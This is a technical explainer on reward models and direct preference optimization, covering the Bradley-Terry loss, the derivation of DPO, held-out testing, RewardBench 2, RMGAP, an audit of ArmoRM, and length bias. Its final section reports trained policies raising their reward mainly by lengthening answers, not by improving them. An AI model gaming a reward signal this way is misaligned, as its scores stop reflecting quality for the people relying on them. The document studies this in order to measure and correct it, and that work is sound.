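# Auditing reward models, and deciding when a separate reward model is worth its cost

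## Reward models and direct preference training: what each one learns

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that rates how good the response is. Developers of large language models train one when they want qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful, accurate and suitably short. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to define these qualities or score each answer. The reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

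The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model by sampling answers and scoring them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter method, DPO, which uses the same preferences to train the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO is the best-known form of direct preference training.

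### Preference pairs

Reward models and direct preference training both start from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from Lambert, a user panics about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick run-through and then some rest. A labeller who finds the second reply better marks it as chosen.

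The labeller can be a person or a program. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists human rankings, automatic checks against a known answer, and the judgments of other language models as sources of labels. Rafailov and colleagues used both human and automatic labels. For film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to label which of two continuations was more positive. For dialogue, they used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic containing 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses, with the one a person preferred marked.

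Some projects collect rankings and then split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. Pairs from one prompt share many of the same responses, and Lambert explains that the developers kept them in one training batch to stop the reward model from overfitting. Labellers sometimes also record how much better the chosen response is, but most developers keep only the choice itself.

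People disagree about these labels fairly often. In a study by Rafailov and colleagues, volunteers compared summaries of Reddit posts written by different systems. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 65% of the time when the two systems were fairly evenly matched, and 87% of the time when one won by a wide margin. A statistical model of preferences therefore has to treat each label as a noisy observation.

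### The Bradley-Terry model and the explicit reward model

The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a label depends on the difference between two scores. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

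$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the warm reply a score of 1.2 and the blunt reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the warm reply 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%.

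Training adjusts the scores so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the average of the following loss over all pairs:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose the warm reply. If the labeller chose the blunt one, the loss is 1.17 and the update pushes the two scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It also treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever the labellers were reacting to in the responses they saw. This doesn't require assuming that human values really lie on one scale.

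Developers usually build an explicit reward model from a trained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number, the score. This takes a single pass through the network. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Developers commonly train on each pair only once to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues trained eight of their eighteen best models on the pairs twice.

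The usual measure of the result is ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, preferably measured on pairs absent from training. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half correct, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 0.8.

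### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Once the reward model exists, the language model goes through another round of training. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before this round serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

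$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can lose its variety and settle on a few high-scoring answers. Ordinary gradient methods cannot pass through the sampling step because a response consists of discrete tokens, so developers use reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which sample responses, score them and make the better ones more likely.

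Reaching the optimum takes a long training run, but its mathematical form is simple. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, so for one prompt the objective is the average of $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

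The denominator on the right does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\ln Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence has a minimum of zero, reached only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response a language model could write.

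### From the optimum to DPO

DPO gets around $Z(x)$ by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The last term is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\ln Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

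$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and to insert the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

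The quantity $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +3 for the warm reply and −5 for the blunt one. The policy is then about 20 times as likely as the reference policy to give the warm reply, and about 1/148 as likely to give the blunt one. The implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.5, a margin of 0.8. The explicit scores of 1.2 and 0.4 had the same margin, so the predicted preference is again 0.69 and the loss is again 0.37.

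Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current ordering is. In the example, the weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-0.8)=0.31\beta$. It approaches $\beta$ when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

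They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish from the others. The theorem does not establish which reward a policy will learn from a limited set of pairs. Razin and colleagues point out that explicit and implicit reward models trained with the same data, loss and starting model can still differ in how accurately they rank unseen responses. They attribute this to the implicit reward's heavier dependence on particular tokens. The policy's training data also differ, because DPO uses responses already in the dataset, while reinforcement learning has the policy generate new ones throughout training and uses the reward model to score them.

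### What preference data leave undetermined

Preference pairs do not fully determine a reward function, because adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, adding 5 turns scores of 1.2 and 0.4 into 6.2 and 5.4, and the predicted preference stays at 0.69. The optimal policy does not change either, because the extra factor $e^{5/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. Comparing scores across prompts can therefore mislead. A response that scores 1.2 on one question is not necessarily better than a response that scores 0.9 on another, since no pair in the training data compared the two.

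The implicit reward can't be shifted in this way, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. But a single pair still doesn't determine the log-ratios of its two replies. Log-ratios of −1 and −9 give the same margin as +3 and −5, and so the same loss, but in the first case both replies have become less likely than they were at the start of training. The lost probability has gone to other responses, about which the pair contains no information.

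Doubling the scale of the scores leaves every ranking, and therefore ranking accuracy, unchanged, but it moves the predicted preference in the example from 0.69 to 0.83. How often labels disagree can determine the scale, to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model fits. The scale strongly affects optimization. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With a gap of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{8}$, about 3,000. Doubling the rewards raises the gap to 1.6 and the multiplier to $e^{16}$, almost nine million, which is the same effect as halving $\beta$.

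Two reward models with identical ranking accuracy can produce very different policies. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of the scores it gives to a policy's responses affect RLHF.

### What an explicit reward model is for

Explicit reward models were originally used for reinforcement learning, but they have other uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model needs no further training, and only the order of the scores matters. However, the method requires generating N responses to every prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues considered impractical even for moderate N. In their dialogue experiment, the gains levelled off at N = 128.

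A reward model can also label new preference pairs. The policy writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring response become the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. Direct preference training can then use these pairs, which combines the two routes. *RightDiff* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which one 7-billion-parameter language model was aligned with preferences derived from several reward models and judges. Developers also use reward model scores to filter training data. Using a single cut-off for all prompts is questionable, because the pairs used to train the reward model do not determine how scores compare from one prompt to another.

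A generative reward model is a language model, either prompted or specially trained, that compares two responses and writes out its reasoning before naming the better one. This takes hundreds of tokens, whereas a scalar reward model, the kind with a linear layer, needs one pass. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge either immediately or after reasoning. Across three benchmarks, it averaged 77.6 when judging immediately and 84.2 when reasoning first. A scalar model of the same size and family reached 83.2, but it was trained on 20 million annotations, while their model used 20,000. On one of the benchmarks, existing generative models did better than scalar models on hard cases but worse on easy ones.

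### Two questions for the developer

A preference label records which response was preferred but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of Bradley-Terry training, which has to infer the reason from patterns in similar examples. If the chosen responses in a dataset are mostly both more accurate and longer, a score that tracks length fits the labels nearly as well as one that tracks accuracy. The difference shows only on responses where length and accuracy don't go together, and a policy in training may drift towards those responses, so that its score rises while its quality falls. A developer who has fitted a reward model therefore needs to know whether its rankings can be trusted outside the training data. Because DPO aims at the same optimum from the same pairs, the developer also needs to know whether a separate reward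 model is worth having.

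## Testing a reward model on data it has not seen

A developer tests whether a reward model's rankings hold outside its training data by measuring its ranking accuracy on preference pairs not used in training. Choosing those pairs takes most of the effort. A careless split between training and test data can make a model that has memorized its data look reliable, and a small test set cannot distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

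### Splitting the data

The simplest split sets aside a random tenth of the pairs, but when one prompt supplies many pairs, the test data is not really unseen. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. After a random split, a response in a test pair has typically appeared in about six training pairs. Sometimes the training labels imply the test label, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A beats C. All pairs from one prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split.

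Splitting by source is stricter, because each preference dataset has its own labelling instructions and its own mix of prompts and response writers, and a reward model can learn these peculiarities along with the preferences. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two public datasets. With the Tulu data, the best model scored 74.3% on spotting factual errors and 71.3% on spotting off-topic answers. With the Skywork data, the figures were 62.9% and 93.7%. Holding out at least one whole source gives the developer a chance to see weaknesses like these, which a test set drawn from the training source might hide.

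The developer also needs a third portion, a validation set, for choosing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the checkpoint to keep. If the developer used the test set for these choices, the chosen model's test score would usually be a little too high, because the highest of, say, ten noisy scores is likely to have been raised by chance.

The next step is to look for overlap between training and test prompts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, describe a way to remove duplicates from a pool of prompts that also works between two datasets. They converted the text to lower case, kept only letters and digits, and removed exact duplicates, which eliminated 712 of 4,275 prompts. They then converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept only one prompt from each group with a cosine similarity above 0.70, which eliminated another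 192.

If the same prompts are used both to choose the reward model and to grade the finished policy, agreement between the two results proves little. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. Public test sets also become less useful over time, because developers start to tune their models to them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which they saw as a possible sign of such tuning.

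### Test sets at increasing distance

A reward model's accuracy on one held-out set applies only to similar data. Testing it on a series of sets, each less like the training data than the last, shows where its rankings start to fail.

The test set closest to the training data uses new prompts from the same distribution and provides the baseline. The second set keeps the prompts but rewords the responses without changing their meaning (a token-level shift), so the original labels still apply, provided that someone checks the rewording. The third uses prompts from a subject or task absent from training (a domain shift), such as code for a model trained on conversation. The fourth has responses from language models that wrote none of the training responses, and the fifth has labels from different annotators. It helps to change one thing at a time. If accuracy falls by ten points on code that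 a new model wrote and new people labelled, nobody can tell which of the three changes caused the drop.

According to Malik and colleagues, three existing benchmarks each start from the prompts of the first RewardBench and alter one property. ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, RM-Bench varies style and length, and M-RewardBench changes the language.

The choice of models that write the test responses can affect a reward model's score. Malik and colleagues took 977 prompts, collected answers from eight language models, and had many reward models score them. They converted the scores to ranks because reward models use different scales. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did, and the pattern remained after separating the reward models by training data. A test set written mostly by Llama could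 therefore inflate the score of a reward model built on Llama when the Llama answers are the correct ones.

### How many pairs a test needs

Ranking accuracy on a sample is an estimate. If a model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model gets 75% of 500 pairs right, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 3.8 points, from about 71% to 79%. The interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so it takes 2,000 pairs to reach plus or minus 1.9 points and about 7,200 to reach plus or minus one point.

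Comparing two models on the same pairs calls for a paired test, such as McNemar's, which uses only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other does not. The remaining pairs contain no information about which model is better. Suppose model A ranks 375 of 500 pairs correctly and model B ranks 390, a difference of three percentage points. Their separate intervals overlap heavily, but that does not rule out a real difference. If B alone is right on 30 pairs and A alone on 15, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If the counts are 70 and 55, the difference in accuracy is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep the result for every pair, not just the totals.

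Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent. A common remedy is to bootstrap by prompt. The developer draws whole prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the accuracy, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, the developer computes the difference in accuracy between them in each round.

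### Label noise and the highest possible score

Wrong labels limit the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels point the wrong way, independently of the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy $a$ then shows a measured accuracy of

$$m=a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%. Differences between models shrink by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels, so a real gap of five points is measured as four.

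The rate at which labellers agree gives a rough upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. In the study of Reddit summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, two people agreed on 65% of the evenly matched pairs. If every pair is equally hard, each person gives the majority answer about 77% of the time, since $0.77^2+0.23^2$ is about 0.65. A reward model's expected accuracy on such labels is then at most 77%. If some pairs are clear and others are toss-ups, the limit is lower, though never below 65%. For the lopsided pairs, on which people agreed 87% of the time, the same reasoning gives a limit between 87% and 93%. A ranking accuracy of 75% can therefore be close to the maximum on subjective comparisons but poor on arithmetic with checked answers.

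Malik and colleagues published scores for 17 of their reward models on several benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Three of the models were deliberately trained on reversed labels to serve as poor controls. The other 14 ranged from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the human votes. The reported correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89 with the controls included, but about 0.46 without them. The human votes made it easy to detect a broken reward model, but were much less useful for telling the decent ones apart.

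The formula above fails when the label errors follow a pattern that the model shares. If labellers favored long answers in both the training and the test data, a model that also favors them will repeat some of the labellers' mistakes, which raises its measured accuracy. Machine labels carry a similar risk. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the Tulu training data and helped label the factual-error questions in RewardBench 2, so part of the Tulu-trained models' lead on those questions may come from GPT-4o's role in both datasets.

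One remedy is to collect several labels for each test pair and report results separately for the pairs whose labels all agree. Another is to test on questions where someone can check why a wrong answer is wrong.

### RewardBench 2 as a worked design

RewardBench 2 mostly takes the second approach. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% are real user queries that had not been published before. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model earns the point only if it scores the correct one highest. Random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when choosing between two responses, which leaves more room between a weak model's score and chance.

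Each domain needed its own way of producing one right response and three wrong ones. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers and also told language models to write some with subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into right and wrong, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. Reward models found natural errors harder to catch than planted ones, so a test set built only from planted errors may overestimate how well a reward model catches errors.

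In Precise Instruction Following, each prompt carries a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether the response obeys it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality about equal. Otherwise, a reward model might have to rank a good answer that breaks the constraint against a poor one that obeys it, and people could disagree about which should rank higher. In Focus, the incorrect responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. Safety leaves out categories where people disagree about what a model should do.

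The Ties domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives red 2.0, green 1.7, violet 1.5 and brown 0.9. The gap between violet and brown is 0.6 and the spread from red to violet is 0.5, so both conditions hold. If red scored 2.4, ordinary ranking accuracy would not change, because the order would still be right, but the spread of 0.9 would exceed the gap. Training on those scores would push a policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

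The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest final score in the paper, 84.1. The margins in the table come from the formula for the 95% interval. The last column gives the best score in each domain among the paper's top models.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team established the correct response | Skywork-V2-Llama | Best in domain |
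|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree | 84.6 ± 3.2 | 87.2 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checks the constraint | 66.3 ± 7.3 | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 ± 6.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 ± 1.7 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Incorrect responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 ± 1.1 | 98.4 |
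| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 90.6 |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed both versions of the benchmark. Its public leaderboard, *reward-bench*, accepts new entries, so the ranking may have changed since the paper.

The top models score close to the maximum on Safety and Focus, but the top 21 range from 35.0 to 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following. That domain is one of the smallest, with a margin of error of about seven points, yet it counts as much toward the average as Focus, which has 495 prompts. Small differences in the overall score are therefore weak grounds for choosing a model, and they can hide large differences within domains. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5 and a model called PGRM averaged 80.0, but Gemini led by 16 points on Math and trailed by 14 on Focus. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, one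 of the benchmark's developers, recommends judging models on the dimensions that matter for the intended use. For reinforcement learning, the reward model also has to suit the policy being trained.

Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first version. The new material is harder, but the format also changed. The first *RewardBench* pairs one chosen response with one rejected response, while *RewardBench 2* tests whether a model ranks the correct response first among four. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would do this only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). The errors are not independent, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response, so the format change probably has a smaller effect than this. Still, the drop is not entirely due to failure on unfamiliar prompts.

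### RMGAP and preferences that vary

RewardBench 2 assumes that each prompt has a correct answer for everyone. Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test whether a reward model can follow a preference that changes with the user. Each of its 1,097 instances contains four responses to the same request, written in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four, and then two paraphrases of the prompt, which gives each instance twelve prompts.

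In one instance about the meaning of armed robbery, one response is a terse legal definition and another is a long, chatty explanation. The definition is right for a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, and the explanation is right for one from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Every response is right for some prompts and wrong for others, so a reward model that ignores the prompt, for example by always favoring one style, gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of four responses exactly 25% of the time.

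Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that they asked to rank all four responses at once, was the best at picking the right response among four, with 49.27% accuracy. The Skywork model nearly matched it at 49.16%. Changing the format from pairs to four candidates lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by 21 points on the same material.

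The Skywork model and Qwen3-235B had similar accuracy but differed widely in consistency, the share of cases in which three wordings of one prompt produce the same order of all four responses. The Skywork model's consistency was 57.95%, and Qwen3-235B's was 16.34%.

RMGAP also allows a direct comparison between an explicit reward model and a DPO policy with the same underlying model. The explicit Tulu 3 reward model ranked 62.68% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.38% for the implicit reward of the Tulu 3 DPO policy. With four candidates, the figures were 39.26% and 31.07%. The DPO policy therefore did not do much better than a score that ignores the prompt. This is one matched comparison on one kind of task. By contrast, when Ai2 launched the earlier benchmark *RewardBench*, three of the five highest-ranked models were DPO models, although these had no explicit counterparts trained to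 match.

RMGAP's scores are less precise than its number of comparisons suggests. Each instance produces 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of almost 40,000. If all of them were independent, the margin of error on a score of 70% would be about half a point. If the comparisons within each instance were perfectly correlated, it would be about 2.7 points. The true margin is probably somewhere in between. This matters when comparing the two Skywork-V2 models, because the Llama version leads the Qwen version by 84.1 to 78.4 on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 67.99 to 69.97 on RMGAP. A two-point lead on RMGAP would need a paired test by instance before anyone relied on it.

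The data are also synthetic. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the filtering. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand. Some of the reward models' apparent errors may come from incorrect labels, and real users may express their preferences less clearly than these prompts do.

### One reward model on three datasets

The choice of test set can reverse the verdict on a reward model. ArmoRM is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that rates a response on 19 named objectives, such as honesty and verbosity, and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model* that the combined score reached 89.0 on the first RewardBench, ahead of the other models they list. Unlike a single score, the named ratings seem to let a developer check which objective drove a result.

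An informal audit that was not peer reviewed tested whether each of the 19 ratings predicts human preferences on its own. A rating passed if it was higher for the chosen response in at least 65% of pairs, with a clearly positive and statistically significant difference. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, only the readability rating passed. The safety rating was higher for the chosen response in 52.0% of pairs, and the helpfulness rating in 42.9%. On the first RewardBench, 17 ratings passed. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, all except readability passed.

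Part of this reversal comes from the threshold. With 800 pairs, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so ratings that scored 61.3% and 59.9% on the Anthropic data were clearly better than chance even though they failed. Much of the rest comes from what the labels mean. The audit pooled Anthropic pairs in which people chose the more helpful reply with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one, which may well be a refusal. A sound measure of helpfulness can score below 50% on the second kind of pair.

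The clearest example of the problem is the verbosity rating, which agreed with the human choice in only 39.0% of the Anthropic pairs. On HelpSteer2 pairs that differed greatly in verbosity and little in anything else, it picked the more verbose response 95.0% of the time. The rating measured verbosity well, but people hadn't been choosing responses for their verbosity in the Anthropic data.

Matched pairs did not confirm that every rating measures what it is named for. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness rating was correct on 67.0% and the safety rating on 71.0%. The margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the difference may be noise, but the pairs gave no sign that the helpfulness rating measured helpfulness better than the safety rating did.

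The audit has two weaknesses. Several of the rating names it uses, including "engagement" and "harmlessness", do not appear in the list that Wang and colleagues published, where the only readability rating is for code. Some of its conclusions about particular names may therefore rest on mislabelled ratings. HelpSteer2 is also not fully independent of ArmoRM, because five of ArmoRM's objectives come from HelpSteer2's predecessor, HelpSteer. The gap between the datasets remains despite these weaknesses, since every test used the same 19 numbers. To check a safety rating, a developer needs several kinds of pairs in which safety decided the label. In the audit, the safety rating ranked 95% of the pairs about offensive requests correctly, but only 60% in another group of RewardBench pairs built around questions that a model should decline to answer.

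## Measuring length bias

A spurious feature is a property that changes a reward model's score without making the response better, and length is the best-documented one. A reward model has a length bias if changing a response's length changes its score but not its quality. Some reward models favor padding, and others give correct answers low scores for being long.

### Where the bias comes from

The bias starts in the preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the chosen response was the longer one in three public datasets. The figure was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions. It was 59.6% in Stack, which takes answers from technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as chosen, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote both good and deliberately bad replies.

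Longer answers deserve some of this advantage because they are often more complete, with room for an example or a step that a shorter answer leaves out. But *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier studies in which annotators often chose the longer response even when the content was the same.

Training can magnify a split as small as 56 to 44 until it dominates a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin between the chosen and rejected scores of each pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the margin was large, the model had mostly scored the longer response higher, even on pairs where the shorter one was the chosen response. The model therefore seems to have learned to score by length from a fairly small set of easy pairs. The WebGPT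 reward model ranked only 61.5% of pairs correctly, yet among eight responses to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

Balancing the data by length doesn't always remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, at every size of length difference. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD, so the surplus of long chosen responses can't be the only cause on RLCD.

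### How much of the early gains came from length

Singhal and colleagues also used PPO to train policies against these reward models, starting from the small language model Llama-7B. Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from longer responses, they sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward within each bin. If a policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, the average reward within bins would have risen.

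The rise in reward within length bins made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer responses. The WebGPT figure is rough because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, giving the highest reward at a target length and less on either side. On WebGPT, the resulting policy won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, while the policy trained on the real reward model won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored long answers themselves. But that can't explain the whole result, because taking the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the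 starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these responses averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's averaged 118. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

These experiments used small policies and weak reward models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But they showed that reward and win rate can rise largely because answers get longer. Policies trained with DPO also tend to write longer answers, so explicit reward models are not the only source of the problem.

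### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

The simplest way to measure length bias is to pool responses to many prompts and correlate their scores with their lengths. But the result depends partly on whether the prompts that attract long responses also get high scores. Preference data don't determine how scores compare across prompts, so the pooled correlation is partly arbitrary.

An invented example with two prompts and three responses to each shows how far this can go:

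| Prompt | Shortest response | Middle response | Longest response | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, score 1.2 | 200 words, score 1.8 | 300 words, score 2.4 | +1 |
| B | 300 words, score 0.4 | 400 words, score 1.0 | 500 words, score 1.6 | +1 |
| Both, pooled | | | | 0 |

For each prompt, the score rises steadily with length, so best-of-N sampling would pick the longest response for both prompts. But the pooled correlation is exactly zero, because prompt B has longer responses and lower scores. Adding 0.8 to all three scores for prompt B would raise the pooled correlation to 0.63 without changing how the responses to either prompt rank.

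*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied a calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) to five reward models. Ignoring the sign, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116.

The correlation within each prompt is a better measure, because best-of-N sampling and the optimum of RLHF depend only on how scores differ between responses to the same prompt. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, preferably from the policy to be trained, computes a correlation for each prompt and averages the results. The spread is also useful, because the average would be zero if the correlation were +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half.

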